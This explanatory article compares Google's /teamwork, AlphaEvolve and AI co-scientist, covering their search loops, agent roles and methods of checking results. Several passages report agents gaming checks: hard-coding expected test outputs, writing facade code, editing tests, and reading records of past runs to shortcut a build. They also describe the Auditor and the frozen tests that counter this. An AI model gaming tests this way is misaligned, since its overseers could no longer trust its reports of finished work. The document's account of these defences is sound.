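# Google's /teamwork compared with AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist

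## The three systems and what is being compared

Google built AI co-scientist, AlphaEvolve and /teamwork to search for new results in science, mathematics and engineering. All three run on Gemini, Google's family of large language models, and make many model calls to work on a single problem. They differ in their inputs and outputs. AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, takes a research question and returns a ranked list of hypotheses. AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, takes a computer program and a way to score it, and returns a program with a better score. /teamwork takes a project description in ordinary language and returns the finished work, which may be a mathematical proof or a large piece of software.

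These systems are built from agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools, such as a terminal where it can run commands, and chooses each next action based on the last result. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay drawing on conversations with ten of the lab's researchers and engineers, adds that an agent can break its goal into steps and run several subagents in parallel. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do one part of a task. Large teams usually also have an orchestrator, an agent that splits the task, assigns the parts and collects the results without doing any of the work itself.

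### What goes in and what comes out

A user of AI co-scientist, which Google now mostly calls Co-Scientist, states a research goal in plain language. A supervisor agent breaks the goal into tasks and coordinates specialized agents, according to Google's *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems*. These agents generate, debate and rank hypotheses in what Kohli and Matias, in *Gemini for Science*, call an "idea tournament". The output includes citations for its claims.

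The microbiologist José Penadés of Imperial College London asked AI co-scientist how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Google DeepMind reports that it returned five possible explanations, ranked by priority, within two days. The top one matched what Penadés's team had spent most of a decade working out and had not yet published. The match is striking, but the output was a list of ideas, and Penadés could recognize the right one because his team had already done the laboratory work.

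AlphaEvolve needs more exact input. The user has to express the problem as code and supply an evaluator, a program that runs a candidate solution and returns one or more scores. For example, an engineer who wants to speed up a routine calculation would supply a working version and an evaluator that checks the answers and measures the running time. AlphaEvolve then generates many variants, keeps those that score highest and produces the next generation from them, without supervision. Its uses, according to Google DeepMind, include designing Google's next TPUs (its own chips for machine learning), analyzing genomic data, and helping Terence Tao work on several problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open.

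/teamwork is a command in Antigravity, a development platform Google introduced in November 2025, where agents plan, carry out and verify tasks across a code editor, a terminal and a web browser (Google, 2025). The framework behind the command is called Teamwork, and Google (2026) describes it as a way for teams of agents to work together on one hard problem for hours or days, criticizing and revising each other's work. The user doesn't need a working program to start from or an evaluator. In the first public demonstration, 93 subagents wrote a small operating system from a single prompt, and staff could play the video game *Doom* on it (Google Antigravity, 2026). The model calls would have cost $916.92 at Google's list prices.

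This freedom means that someone has to define success anew for each /teamwork project, whereas an AlphaEvolve user defines it before the search begins, because the evaluator is part of the input. *Google 又把 Agent 玩出新高度* (郑, 2026) describes an opening stage in which the main agent and the user agree on the goal, scope, deliverables and acceptance criteria, and work starts only after the user confirms this description.

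### The announcement of 13 November 2026

On 13 November 2026, Google Research published *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork*, a post by Vahab Mirrokni, one of its vice presidents. The post presented results in mathematics, chemistry, systems software and machine-learning engineering, all obtained with human experts, and opened the tools to people outside the company. According to *Antigravity* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the post, outside users could now run /teamwork in Antigravity with Gemini 4 models, along with /boost, a lighter command for everyday programming. Gemini 4 was Google's newest generation of models. One of them, Gemini 4 Argon, had become generally available to developers, companies, scientists and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

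Cornelißen reports that in two weeks, agents translated the remaining C++ code of Zircon, an operating-system kernel, into about 800,000 lines of Rust. Another team rewrote a video decoder in Rust, making it 20 to 30 percent faster than the original. In chemistry, according to 郑, 30 agents worked on identifying molecules from their nuclear magnetic resonance spectra, and the first-ranked answer was exactly right in 95 percent of cases.

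Both software projects used a Teamwork pattern for rewriting code. Patterns are ready-made ways for a team to work on one kind of task. Google listed this one as "soon to be available", so a person who tried /teamwork on 13 November got the framework and the models but not the pattern used to move the kernel to Rust.

Cornelißen mistakenly presents /teamwork as a new command. Google Antigravity had released it on 19 May 2026 as /teamwork-preview, a research preview for subscribers to a $200-a-month plan, with the same orchestration that had produced the operating system. On 31 August, Google reported that Teamwork, running on the earlier model Gemini 3.7 Flash, had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In September, *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026), by researchers at Google and outside mathematicians, mentioned that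 outside users could already access the Long Proof pattern through Teamwork. On 15 October, Fraga (2026), in *Google quer transformar uma única instrução em uma equipe inteira de agentes*, was still introducing the feature to Brazilian readers as Teamwork Preview. In November, Google made it more widely available, with stronger models, after paying users had been running it for six months.

### Proposing an answer and checking it

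Each of the three systems produces many candidate answers, most of them bad. The systems are still useful because, for many problems, checking an answer is far easier than finding one.

For example, suppose a school has to fit 40 exams into 10 time slots so that none of its 600 pupils has two exams at once. There are 10<sup>40</sup> ways to assign the exams to the slots, far too many to try, but checking a proposed timetable is easy. If each pupil sits eight exams, there are 28 pairs of exams per pupil that might collide, or 16,800 pairs for the whole school, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. As long as the check is sound, the school can safely accept a timetable that passes it, even from a stranger or a language model that is wrong nine times out of ten.

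A program that counts the collisions would be an evaluator in the sense above. The count can guide a search, since a timetable with 12 collisions is better than one with 30. Google's November post calls the corresponding part of /teamwork a falsifier, meaning a program or an agent that tries to show that a candidate is wrong. One pupil with two exams at nine o'clock on Monday is enough to show that a timetable is wrong. Either kind of check covers only what somebody thought to include, so a timetable with no collisions may still have an exam on a public holiday.

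The check has to be separate from whatever made the proposal, because language models state wrong answers confidently. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of teams of agents searching for proofs, describes one such case. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed to have solved a problem, giving the exact value as 3/5 and saying that an impossibility bound of 2/3 from earlier work was loose. Both statements were false. The coordinating program sent the attempt to three other models for review, and two rejected it on mathematical grounds. The call to the third ended in a technical error, which the software stored as a rejection, so the record looked like a unanimous verdict. The bad proof did not get through, but nobody could have detected the fault from the output. If the software had stored errors as approvals, the failed call would have counted in the proof's favour.

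The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that 6.5 percent of the answers from Aletheia, a different Google system that works on mathematics, were useful in an evaluation across 700 open problems. This was early in 2026, and models have improved a great deal since. The figure still shows why checking matters so much, because that success rate is excellent if a machine can throw out the failures but close to worthless if a specialist has to spend a day on each one.

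Google DeepMind's essay mainly argues that agents have made ideas and candidate solutions abundant and fairly cheap, while testing them remains as slow and expensive as ever in most sciences. An agent can suggest a gene that might reverse the ageing of cells, but someone then has to test it by growing cells, which takes time. If the essay is right, a system that proposes ten times as many hypotheses may add little to a field whose laboratories are already at capacity.

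### Four kinds of check

The results of the three systems are supported by proof, running code, laboratory experiments or expert judgment, which are not equally reliable.

Proof is the strictest. Suppose somebody claims that nine slots are too few for the school's timetable. No single timetable can prove this, since the claim is about all possible timetables, so the argument has to cover every case. Mathematicians usually write such arguments in prose, which can read smoothly even when a definition shifts halfway through, a boundary case is missing, or a theorem is applied where its conditions don't hold. 郑 names these three as the gaps that Lean closes. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Every definition, auxiliary result and inference has to be in a form that Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts. A human reader still has to confirm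 that the formal statement of the theorem means the same as the intended one, but that takes much less time than reading the proof.

Running the code is the natural check for software and for anything else that an evaluator can score. It is quick and anyone with the code can repeat it, but it covers only the cases that were run. A decoder that reproduces a thousand test videos bit for bit could still fail on the next one. An agent that can edit the tests may also change them until its code passes. Cornelißen explains that Google therefore checks its code rewrites against the original test suite, which the agents are not allowed to change.

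In chemistry, biology and materials science, a computer's score is usually only a prediction. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve's best-scoring materials are leads, and that a promising catalyst still has to be made and measured in the lab. Experiments take weeks or months and their results are noisy, but they are the only one of the four checks that can reveal a mistake in how the scoring program models nature.

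Expert judgment covers what is left, including whether a hypothesis is new and whether it is worth a year of work. It is the most flexible check and the easiest to get wrong. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leads of Co-Scientist, told Google DeepMind that one invented claim on page ten can invalidate an entire output, and that it may take a specialist to catch it. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion" as AI systems produce mathematics faster than people can review it. Review of one agent's work by another also falls into this category. A reviewing model can find real errors, as two of the three did in *Viva La Vida*, but it is fallible in much the same ways as the model that wrote the proof, so its approval is much weaker evidence that a proof is correct than verification in Lean.

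AlphaEvolve is designed to check its results by running code. AI co-scientist uses language models to rank its hypotheses and leaves the experiment to the user. /teamwork has no fixed kind of check. According to Cornelißen, the falsifier may be a test suite, a simulator, Lean, or the processor counters that measure how fast a program runs. Whether a /teamwork result deserves trust therefore depends on the particular project.

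### The questions of the comparison, and where the evidence comes from

The most important points of comparison are who can use the systems, which problems they cover, and how their results are verified. Improving one of these can weaken another. AlphaEvolve requires an evaluator, which excludes many problems and users but also makes a good score meaningful. AI co-scientist accepts almost any research question, but a user without a laboratory can do little with the answer. With /teamwork, Google is trying to reach more users and cover more problems while keeping mechanical checks wherever a project allows them.

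Most of the evidence on these systems comes from Google's blog posts, technical papers and interviews with its staff. The articles by Cornelißen and 郑 provide useful detail but rely on what Google published for the results. Outside Google, *Nature* published the Co-Scientist research in May 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026), and a team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong supplied the overall strategy for the proof of the Boolean function conjecture.

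A proof that Lean accepts is correct whoever publishes it. Google's authorship matters more for success rates, because the company chooses which projects to write about. When Google listed seven open problems in August, it did not say how many problems Teamwork had failed on. It also did not report how many tokens the code rewrites it presented in November used, or how much they cost.

Not every recent Google result came from one of the three systems. Around the same time as the /teamwork results, Google published a proof of a geometric conjecture almost 70 years old, the three-dimensional case of Hadwiger's covering problem. The proof came from an experimental set-up of agents on another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and 郑 points out that Google did not label it as a standard /teamwork run.

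## How AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist work

AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist both use evolutionary search, repeatedly changing candidates, scoring them and building on the better ones. The method is decades older than language models. In its classical form, programmers wrote fixed rules for altering a program, such as swapping parts between two versions. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) points out that such rules are hard to design. A language model can instead read the program and propose a change that makes sense for it. AI co-scientist does the same with hypotheses written in prose.

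### AlphaEvolve's loop

The user starts with a seed program, the working code that AlphaEvolve will try to improve. Special comments mark each block that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest of the code is a fixed skeleton that connects these blocks to the evaluator. The marked code has to be complete, but it can be very poor, and Novikov and colleagues mention one-line functions that return a constant. The evaluator is usually a Python function that returns scores, and higher scores are better. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, users also describe the problem in ordinary language, and this description goes into the prompt.

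The loop looks roughly like this:

```
score the seed program and put it in the database
repeat until the computing budget runs out:
    parent, inspirations = choose programs from the database
    prompt  = instructions + parent + inspirations + their scores
    changes = answer of a Gemini model to the prompt
    child   = parent with the changes applied
    scores  = result of running the evaluator on child
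    if the scores are promising, add child to the database
return the best program
```

The parent is the program the model has to modify. The inspirations are other programs from earlier rounds, and the prompt includes their scores to show the model what has worked so far. Users can add equations, code or whole research papers to the prompt. They can also let a model write part of the instructions, and AlphaEvolve then evolves the instructions in a separate database, the same way it evolves the programs.

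The model normally answers with a list of replacements, each with an exact passage from the parent and the new code to put in its place. In an illustration from the paper, the parent trains an image classifier that gets 86.2 percent of images right. The model suggests doubling the blocks of layers from three to six and using a different training algorithm, and explains why in a few sentences. AlphaEvolve makes the replacements, and the evaluator scores the new version on how well it performs, regardless of the model's reasons.

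The 2025 version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and produced most of the ideas, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced a better one. Many rounds of the loop run at the same time, since the aim is to test as many ideas as possible within the compute budget rather than to finish any single round quickly.

Testing a candidate program can take far more computing than generating it, so AlphaEvolve can run candidates through increasingly hard tests and drop the weak ones early. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, spread over many machines. FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system of this kind, needed evaluators that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of answers from its language model. AlphaEvolve can work on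 hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of answers.

If AlphaEvolve always chose the highest-scoring program as the next parent, it could get stuck on an approach that no small change improves, even though a lower-scoring one might have led further. The database therefore uses ideas from two older techniques. One, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of traits that distinguish the kinds, so a short program with a mediocre score can survive because it is the best of the short ones. The other technique divides the programs into "islands" that evolve mostly separately, which keeps one early success from taking over the whole population. Novikov and colleagues don't give the exact rule AlphaEvolve uses to combine the two.

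The AlphaEvolve paper reports that scoring candidates on several measures often helps, even when the user cares about only one. It suggests this may be because programs that do well on different measures tend to be built differently, which gives the model more varied examples to learn from.

For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for the answer instead of evolving the answer directly. Each search program had a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, and started from the best construction found so far. The early programs were good at making large gains from a random start, and the later ones were good at fine-tuning a nearly optimal construction, so no single program had to be good at both.

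Google has since turned AlphaEvolve into a cloud product without changing the basic loop. Users must still provide working code and define the metrics, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*. They can now choose several models and set each one's share of the calls, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. By default, the model receives only the marked block, but users can include the surrounding code. The reference advises keeping background material under 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) because longer prompts lead to worse changes.

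Another addition, an interactive interface for setting up experiments and following their progress, helps people state their problem. The researchers built it after the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months refining their tasks, because they often noticed a missing constraint only when they saw AlphaEvolve's results. Their experience shows that users rarely have a ready-made evaluator, even in mathematics.

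### Spheres in eleven dimensions

One of AlphaEvolve's results, on the kissing number, shows what a score can prove. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is six in two dimensions, where the spheres are circles, and 12 in three. Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed in 1694 whether a 13th sphere might fit in three dimensions, and no one proved that it can't until more than two centuries later. Mathematicians know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24, according to *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026).

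A computer can check an arrangement of spheres in eleven dimensions by treating each point as a list of eleven numbers and calculating distances with Pythagoras' theorem. If all the spheres have radius 1 and the central one sits at the origin, the centre of every sphere touching it is at distance 2 from the origin. Two of these outer spheres don't overlap if their centres are at least 2 apart. An arrangement of 593 outer spheres has 175,528 pairs to check, which takes a computer very little time.

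The centres' coordinates usually have infinitely many decimals, so a computer that rounds them could miss a tiny overlap. Novikov and colleagues avoid this by using points with whole-number coordinates, which a computer can handle exactly. These points give only the directions in which to place the spheres. The spheres fit if the smallest distance between any two points is at least as large as the largest distance of any point from the origin. In a triangle formed by the origin and two of the points, the side between the two points is then at least as long as the other sides. The angle opposite it, at the origin, is therefore at least as large as the other angles, which makes it at least 60 degrees. Two centres at distance 2 from the origin, with an angle of at least 60 degrees between them, are at least 2 apart.

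The check for five coins in the plane uses the points (10, 0), (3, 9), (−8, 6), (−8, −6) and (3, −9). The largest squared distance from the origin is 100, and the smallest squared distance between two points is 130. Since 130 is more than 100, this proves that five coins fit around a central one.

It doesn't show that five is the maximum, though, and in fact six coins fit. The check in eleven dimensions has the same limitation. A valid arrangement of 593 spheres proves that the kissing number is at least 593, but no score for this arrangement can show that 594 is impossible, because that would take an argument about every possible arrangement. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later report on AlphaEvolve's work in mathematics, reports that there was no framework for using AlphaEvolve to establish strong upper bounds on kissing numbers.

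For this problem, the researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a fixed number of directions. An evaluator can then measure how much the spheres overlap, and this measurement guides the search just as the number of collisions does for the school timetable.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record. Less than a year later, on 13 April 2026, Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) announced an arrangement of 604, found by AI agents on a public platform where they share partial solutions and build on each other's work. The record was still 604 in late September, when *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the problem. The system of agents it describes improved the lower bounds in nineteen different dimensions, but not in the eleventh. AI Engineer's *Einstein Arena*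 (2026), an account of a talk by James Zou, makes clear that nobody has shown 604 to be the maximum. AlphaEvolve's proof of 593 as a lower bound is still valid, though the maximum is now known to be at least 604.

### AI co-scientist's agents

A user gives AI co-scientist a research goal, which can be a single sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. The system turns the goal into a plan that includes the criteria for judging hypotheses. By default, a hypothesis should fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*).

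A Supervisor agent keeps a queue of tasks and assigns them to six kinds of specialized agents. It periodically calculates statistics, such as how many hypotheses still need review and whether new ideas or improved versions of old ones are doing better. It uses these statistics to decide which agents to run next and when to stop. In the published experiments, all the agents ran on Gemini 2.0 and differed in their instructions and tools.

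The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It searches the web for research articles, summarizes them and looks for new directions. It can also simulate a debate between several experts, with the model playing all the parts, and take the final hypothesis.

The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first removes obviously flawed ideas in a quick review without web search, then uses search to compare the remaining ideas with the literature. Search greatly improves its judgment of novelty. When Gottweis and colleagues tested the agent on already published ideas, it gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

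A deeper review breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions and examines each one separately. One published example reviews the hypothesis that KIRA6, a compound that blocks the protein IRE1α, could treat acute myeloid leukaemia. It lists seven assumptions and rates six as plausible, though several of those only on condition that someone tests them. It rates the other, that the compound is tolerably safe, as unknown. If an assumption turns out to be wrong, the agent also considers whether the hypothesis depends on it.

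The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, which helps remove duplicates and choose which hypotheses to compare. The Ranking agent makes the comparisons in the tournament described below.

The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the top-ranked ones. It may combine two, simplify one to make it easier to test, look up literature to fill a gap in the reasoning, or deliberately move away from the existing ideas. It keeps the original hypotheses, and the new versions have to compete against them, so a failed improvement can't erase a good idea.

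Finally, the Meta-review agent looks for recurring objections in the reviews and debates. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for drugs against ALS, a disease of the nervous system. Perhaps 90 percent of the reviews of a proposed drug mention that it has trouble getting from the blood into the brain. The Meta-review agent adds this point to the instructions for later reviews, so that all of them check it. The system learns during a run through such changes to its prompts, without any change to the model itself. At the end, the same agent writes an overview of the best hypotheses for the scientist.

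At any time, the scientist can change the goal, review a hypothesis or enter one of their own, which then competes with the rest.

### The tournament and the Elo rating

Language models are not very good at scoring ideas consistently. Comparing two ideas is easier, and the tournament consists entirely of such comparisons. For two top-ranked hypotheses, the Ranking agent simulates a scientific debate over several turns about their novelty, correctness and testability, then decides which is better. It compares lower-ranked hypotheses in a single turn to save computation. The debates also reduce a bias toward the hypothesis listed second, which Gottweis and colleagues found with a simpler prompt.

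The agent compares only some pairs of hypotheses. It prioritizes pairs that are similar, and hypotheses that are new or near the top of the ranking.

The results feed into an Elo rating, a number borrowed from chess that ranks candidates by their wins and losses against each other. Each hypothesis starts at 1200. If hypothesis A has the rating Ra and hypothesis B has the rating Rb, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(Rb − Ra)/400</sup>)

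where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Suppose that A has reached 1400 and B is new, at 1200. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10<sup>−0.5</sup> is about 0.316, so A's expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. In other words, A should win about three matches in four. B's expected score is the remaining 0.24.

After the match, each rating changes by a step size multiplied by the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a step size of 32, for example, a win for A adds 32 × (1 − 0.76), or about 7.7 points, which raises A to 1407.7 and lowers B to 1192.3. If B wins instead, it gains about 24.3 points and A loses the same amount. An upset here moves the ratings about three times as far as an expected win, so a good newcomer can climb quickly.

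The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every hypothesis would change nothing. A rating of 1400 therefore means only that a hypothesis did well against the others in the same tournament. Even if all of them are poor, one still ranks first. A single number also can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This can easily happen when A is the most original idea, B the most plausible and C the easiest to test. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has limitations but consider it a good guide to relative rank.

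AI co-scientist's design has changed little since February 2025. The revised version of the paper has the same Supervisor and six agents, and its experiments still use Gemini 2.0. The framework doesn't depend on a particular model, and its developers expect newer ones such as Gemini 3 to produce better hypotheses.

### Scores from code and rankings from debates

Both systems build on the candidates they judge best, so errors in judging can accumulate. AlphaEvolve's main protection is that a program does the judging. If a model misunderstands the problem and writes nonsensical code, the code fails or gets a low score, and the mistake usually goes no further. Novikov and colleagues draw this contrast with AI co-scientist and argue that judging by program lets AlphaEvolve keep evolving programs over many steps.

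AI co-scientist uses the same language model to write hypotheses and to judge them. The model's random misjudgements tend to average out over many matches, but its consistent preferences do not. If the model overrates hypotheses with detailed biological mechanisms, for example, those hypotheses will win more matches than they should, the Evolution agent will produce more of them, and a longer tournament will make this worse. On exam questions with known answers, higher-rated answers were more often correct, which is encouraging, but open research questions have no known answers to check the ratings against. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the rating is not based on independent ground truth.

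The two approaches overlap somewhat. AlphaEvolve can ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to program, such as simplicity, although its developers haven't optimized it for this. AI co-scientist can consult specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Novikov and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with language models giving feedback on broad ideas before a system turns them into code it can test.

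In most of biology, though, researchers have to run an experiment to find out whether a top-ranked hypothesis is right. One hypothesis predicted that the compound KIRA6 would work especially well against leukaemia cells with a certain mutation, and it named a line of such cells, MOLM-13, as the target. When researchers tested KIRA6, they needed a concentration of 1,750 nanomolar to halve the viability of the MOLM-13 cells, almost ten times as much as for the non-leukaemic control cells. The compound had still been worth testing, because 10 nanomolar was enough in a different leukaemia line, KG-1a.

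## How /teamwork organizes and checks its agents

AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist each follow one procedure for every problem. /teamwork has a general team of agents for any request, and patterns for particular kinds of task. Google Antigravity described the general team in May 2026, when it released /teamwork-preview. The team consists of ordinary Antigravity subagents with different instructions, which total many thousands of lines. Google was still revising the design then, so details may have changed.

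### The seven roles

A project starts with the Sentinel, which deals with the user. The Sentinel turns the user's request into a structured statement of what they want, starts the Orchestrator and supervises the project until it is finished. It doesn't write code, analyze logs or make technical decisions.

The Orchestrator divides the project into milestones for other subagents to reach. It doesn't even run a build, the step that turns source code into a working program. One likely benefit is that the agent keeping track of the whole project doesn't have to read thousands of lines of compiler errors.

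The Explorer studies the requirements and the logs of earlier attempts, then writes a strategy for the Orchestrator to act on. The Worker carries out the strategy, builds the program and runs the tests. Three more agents examine the result. The Reviewer checks the design, unusual inputs, and whether the program's parts exchange data in the agreed form. The Critic tries to break the program and looks for behaviour that the existing tests don't cover. The Auditor checks whether the solution is genuine.

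Suppose the milestone is a file system, the part of an operating system that stores and finds files. The Explorer might propose a layout for the disk, and the Worker would write the code for it. The Reviewer might notice that a very long file name overwrites the start of the next file. The Critic might fill the disk and then try to save one more file. The Auditor would check that the file-reading function reads from the disk instead of just returning the text needed to pass the test.

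Under this division, the agent that wrote the code doesn't decide whether it is good enough. In the May demonstration, though, all seven agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so they had different instructions but shared the same knowledge, including any errors in it.

### Keeping a team running for days

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. When a team of agents wrote the operating system for the demonstration, it made 15,314 model calls and used over 2.6 billion tokens, or about 170,000 per call, including stored text that the models reread. The Orchestrator is especially likely to fill its context window because it works on the project from start to finish.

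Google Antigravity replaces the Orchestrator during the run to keep its context window from filling up. After starting a set number of subagents, the Orchestrator writes the complete state of the project to handoff files, stops its background tasks and starts a successor with the same goals and permissions. The successor continues from the files, and the old Orchestrator shuts down. The number of subagents is only a rough guide to how full the context window is, but it is easy to track. The method depends on good notes. If the files don't explain why the old Orchestrator rejected a design, the successor won't have that information.

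A single stuck agent, such as one caught in an infinite loop or waiting for a crashed compiler, could also hold up the whole team. The subagents therefore record their progress in files, and a scheduled task checks when each file last changed. If a file has gone too long without an update, the Sentinel stops the agent responsible and starts a replacement. An agent that keeps reporting progress while trying the same useless repair would pass this check, so the team still needs the Reviewer and the Orchestrator to notice that nothing is improving.

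The preview ran on the user's own computer, which had to stay awake the whole time. If a team used up the user's quota, the user could buy more credits and tell the team to continue from where it stopped.

### The Auditor

Language models sometimes make a test pass without doing the task. If a test expects a program to sort 5, 2, 9 into 2, 5, 9, an agent can write a function that returns 2, 5, 9 for every input. It can also write a façade, code that looks from the outside like the requested component but doesn't implement it. Both would pass a test suite that checks too few cases.

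The Auditor looks for such tricks with static analysis, which examines code without running it. This is separate from any check of whether the code gives correct answers. Once the Orchestrator considers all milestones complete, the system forces a final audit before the Sentinel can tell the user that the work is done.

Google's developers had already seen agents cheat in another way. The first complete build of the operating system finished suspiciously quickly, and it turned out the agents had been reading conversations from past runs that the developers had forgotten to clear. The developers added safeguards and started the project over. Static analysis alone would probably not have caught this, because code copied from an earlier run can be genuine. Preventing it requires controlling which files the agents can open. In the November version, according to Cornelißen, each agent receives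 only the files and tools it needs for its part of the task. The stated purpose is to keep agents from losing track during runs of several days, but the restriction also gives them fewer opportunities to find an answer they shouldn't see.

### The Long Proof pattern

Unlike software, a long mathematical proof usually can't be tested while it is being written. Google's pattern for such proofs, Long Proof, comes from a system that *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The system targets open problems whose proofs can be too long for a single model answer, and one of its drafts ran to 75 pages. One unsupported step in an argument that long can invalidate everything that follows.

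The system therefore develops strategies before attempting the proof. Many agents work in parallel, and each writes a "strategy card" with the exact target, one main route to it and at most two backups. The card also names the first hard obstacle, separates proved facts from guesses and lists every doubt that could block the route.

Each card then goes to a falsifier, another agent instructed to attack the strategy, not improve it. It looks for counterexamples, hidden assumptions, theorems applied where their conditions don't hold, and inequalities that point the wrong way. It can conclude that the strategy survives, needs weakening or repair, should be rejected, or is false. To declare a strategy false, it needs a valid argument or a test that others can repeat. If a program written to test a claim merely crashes, that counts as missing evidence.

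Further agents merge the cards in stages. In the configuration used for a benchmark of research-level proofs, they reduced 32 cards to 16, then eight, five and finally one. Each merging agent reads up to five randomly drawn cards, together with the objections to them, and writes a new card, which gets its own falsifier. The groups can overlap, so one card may influence several new ones. In the first stage, 16 agents read five cards each, so each of the 32 cards is read 2.5 times on average.

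Some cards may also be left out by chance. Each agent has a 27/32 chance of not receiving a particular card, so the chance that none of the 16 receives it is (27/32)<sup>16</sup>, or about 6.6 percent. On average, about two of the 32 cards never reach a merging agent. Lin and colleagues worry about a related loss, in which a rare but promising idea disappears among many versions of a more popular one. They suggest grouping similar strategies and developing each group separately, and report that this seemed to help in some preliminary runs.

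The procedure is structured like a knockout tournament, except that agents merge cards instead of choosing a winner. A merging agent may combine two routes, repair one or leave a disagreement open. It must answer every serious objection or pass it on, so the final card includes any unresolved weaknesses.

A "readiness gate" then checks whether the strategy is definite enough to become a plan. Some steps may still be unproved, as long as each is stated precisely and has a plausible path to a proof. If a missing step could force a change in the whole approach, the strategy goes back for more exploration. This prevents the system from spending days on the details of a proof whose main idea doesn't work.

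Once a strategy passes, an agent divides it into sections and lists which earlier sections each one needs. For example, section 1 might define a construction, section 2 prove that it always exists, section 3 prove that it is small, and section 4 combine these facts. Sections 2 and 3 depend only on section 1, so different agents can work on them at the same time, while section 4 must wait for both. For a difficult section, the system produces 16 candidates and reduces them to one in the same way as the strategies, with a falsifier for each. A local reviewer then compares the section with its assignment. If the section fails, agents try again using the failed version and the criticism, and the other finished sections don't change.

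Finally, several reviewers read the assembled proof from start to finish. They look in particular for mistakes that can't be seen in any single section, such as a result used under the wrong assumptions. The system then combines their reports. One concrete fatal error is enough to reject a proof, however many reviewers approved it, because their approval doesn't make the error any less real. After a rejection, the agents revise the affected sections or, if the strategy itself has failed, go back to exploring.

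The next round gets the rejected draft, its reviews and a shared "knowledge directory" of lemmas (smaller results used in larger proofs), references, observations, and failed approaches with the exact point where each failed. A curator agent collects these directly from the strategies and objections, so a useful fact can be kept even if merging drops the card it came from. In one experiment, the system ran 15 rounds of exploration, building on earlier partial results and failures throughout.

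The lemmas in the directory come with supporting arguments and caveats, but they don't have to pass a formal check first. The record of dead ends is also only advice. Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026), in *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, found that telling a model about past errors doesn't reliably stop it from repeating them. They added restrictions, each based on a failed candidate, to an AlphaEvolve-style search that converted two functions of a particle-physics simulator to run on graphics processors. The system rejected or repaired new candidates that broke a restriction, and the share of candidates that passed the required correctness checks rose from 55 to 90 percent. Long Proof might benefit from similar restrictions, although enforcing a rule about code is much easier than recognizing the same bad idea in two differently worded proofs.

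### Rewrite and /boost

The Rewrite pattern moves a large program from one programming language to another. According to Cornelißen, it has two main rules. Agents can start on a module, a part of the program, only when the modules it depends on already compile in the new language. They also may not change the original test suite.

The first rule prevents a common shortcut. If an agent translates a program's photo display code before anyone has translated the code that opens image files, it may add a placeholder that always returns the same picture. The display code then appears to work, and the placeholder may stay in the program. If the code that opens image files has to compile first, the agent can use it instead of a placeholder.

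The ban on writing to test files prevents agents from tampering with the tests, while the Auditor has to recognize cheating in finished code. An agent could still write code that returns the expected answers without computing them, so even a team with frozen tests has a use for an Auditor.

An experiment in *Agent Refactor Reporting*, from a project called assay, illustrates why model review would be a poor substitute for the tests. Researchers removed one behavioural check from a finished revision of real software, then gave agents the revision and a log in which another agent had declared the work complete. A hidden test failed until the agent restored the check. When the revision had only moved code to new files, and the log showed the old and new versions side by side, agents restored the check in all 36 sessions. When the revision was a real rewrite of 2,782 lines, agents running on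 12 different models restored it in only eight of 74 sessions.

Size was probably not the only reason. In one version of a rewrite, each old check became one matching rule in the new code, and the agents succeeded in all 11 sessions. The experiment covers a single company's code and doesn't isolate the cause, but translating C++ into Rust is closer to the rewrites that agents handled badly than to the moves. A good test suite detects a missing behaviour even when the new code looks nothing like the old, but the frozen tests won't detect the loss of a behaviour that the original programmers never tested.

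The lighter command, /boost, alternates between solving and checking instead of dividing the work among a large team. Each revision starts from the result of the previous step. Cornelißen reports that Google found this better for tightly connected code. If one agent changes a program's date format while four others are writing code for the old one, those four have to redo their work. Agents that take turns avoid this problem but lose the speed of working in parallel.

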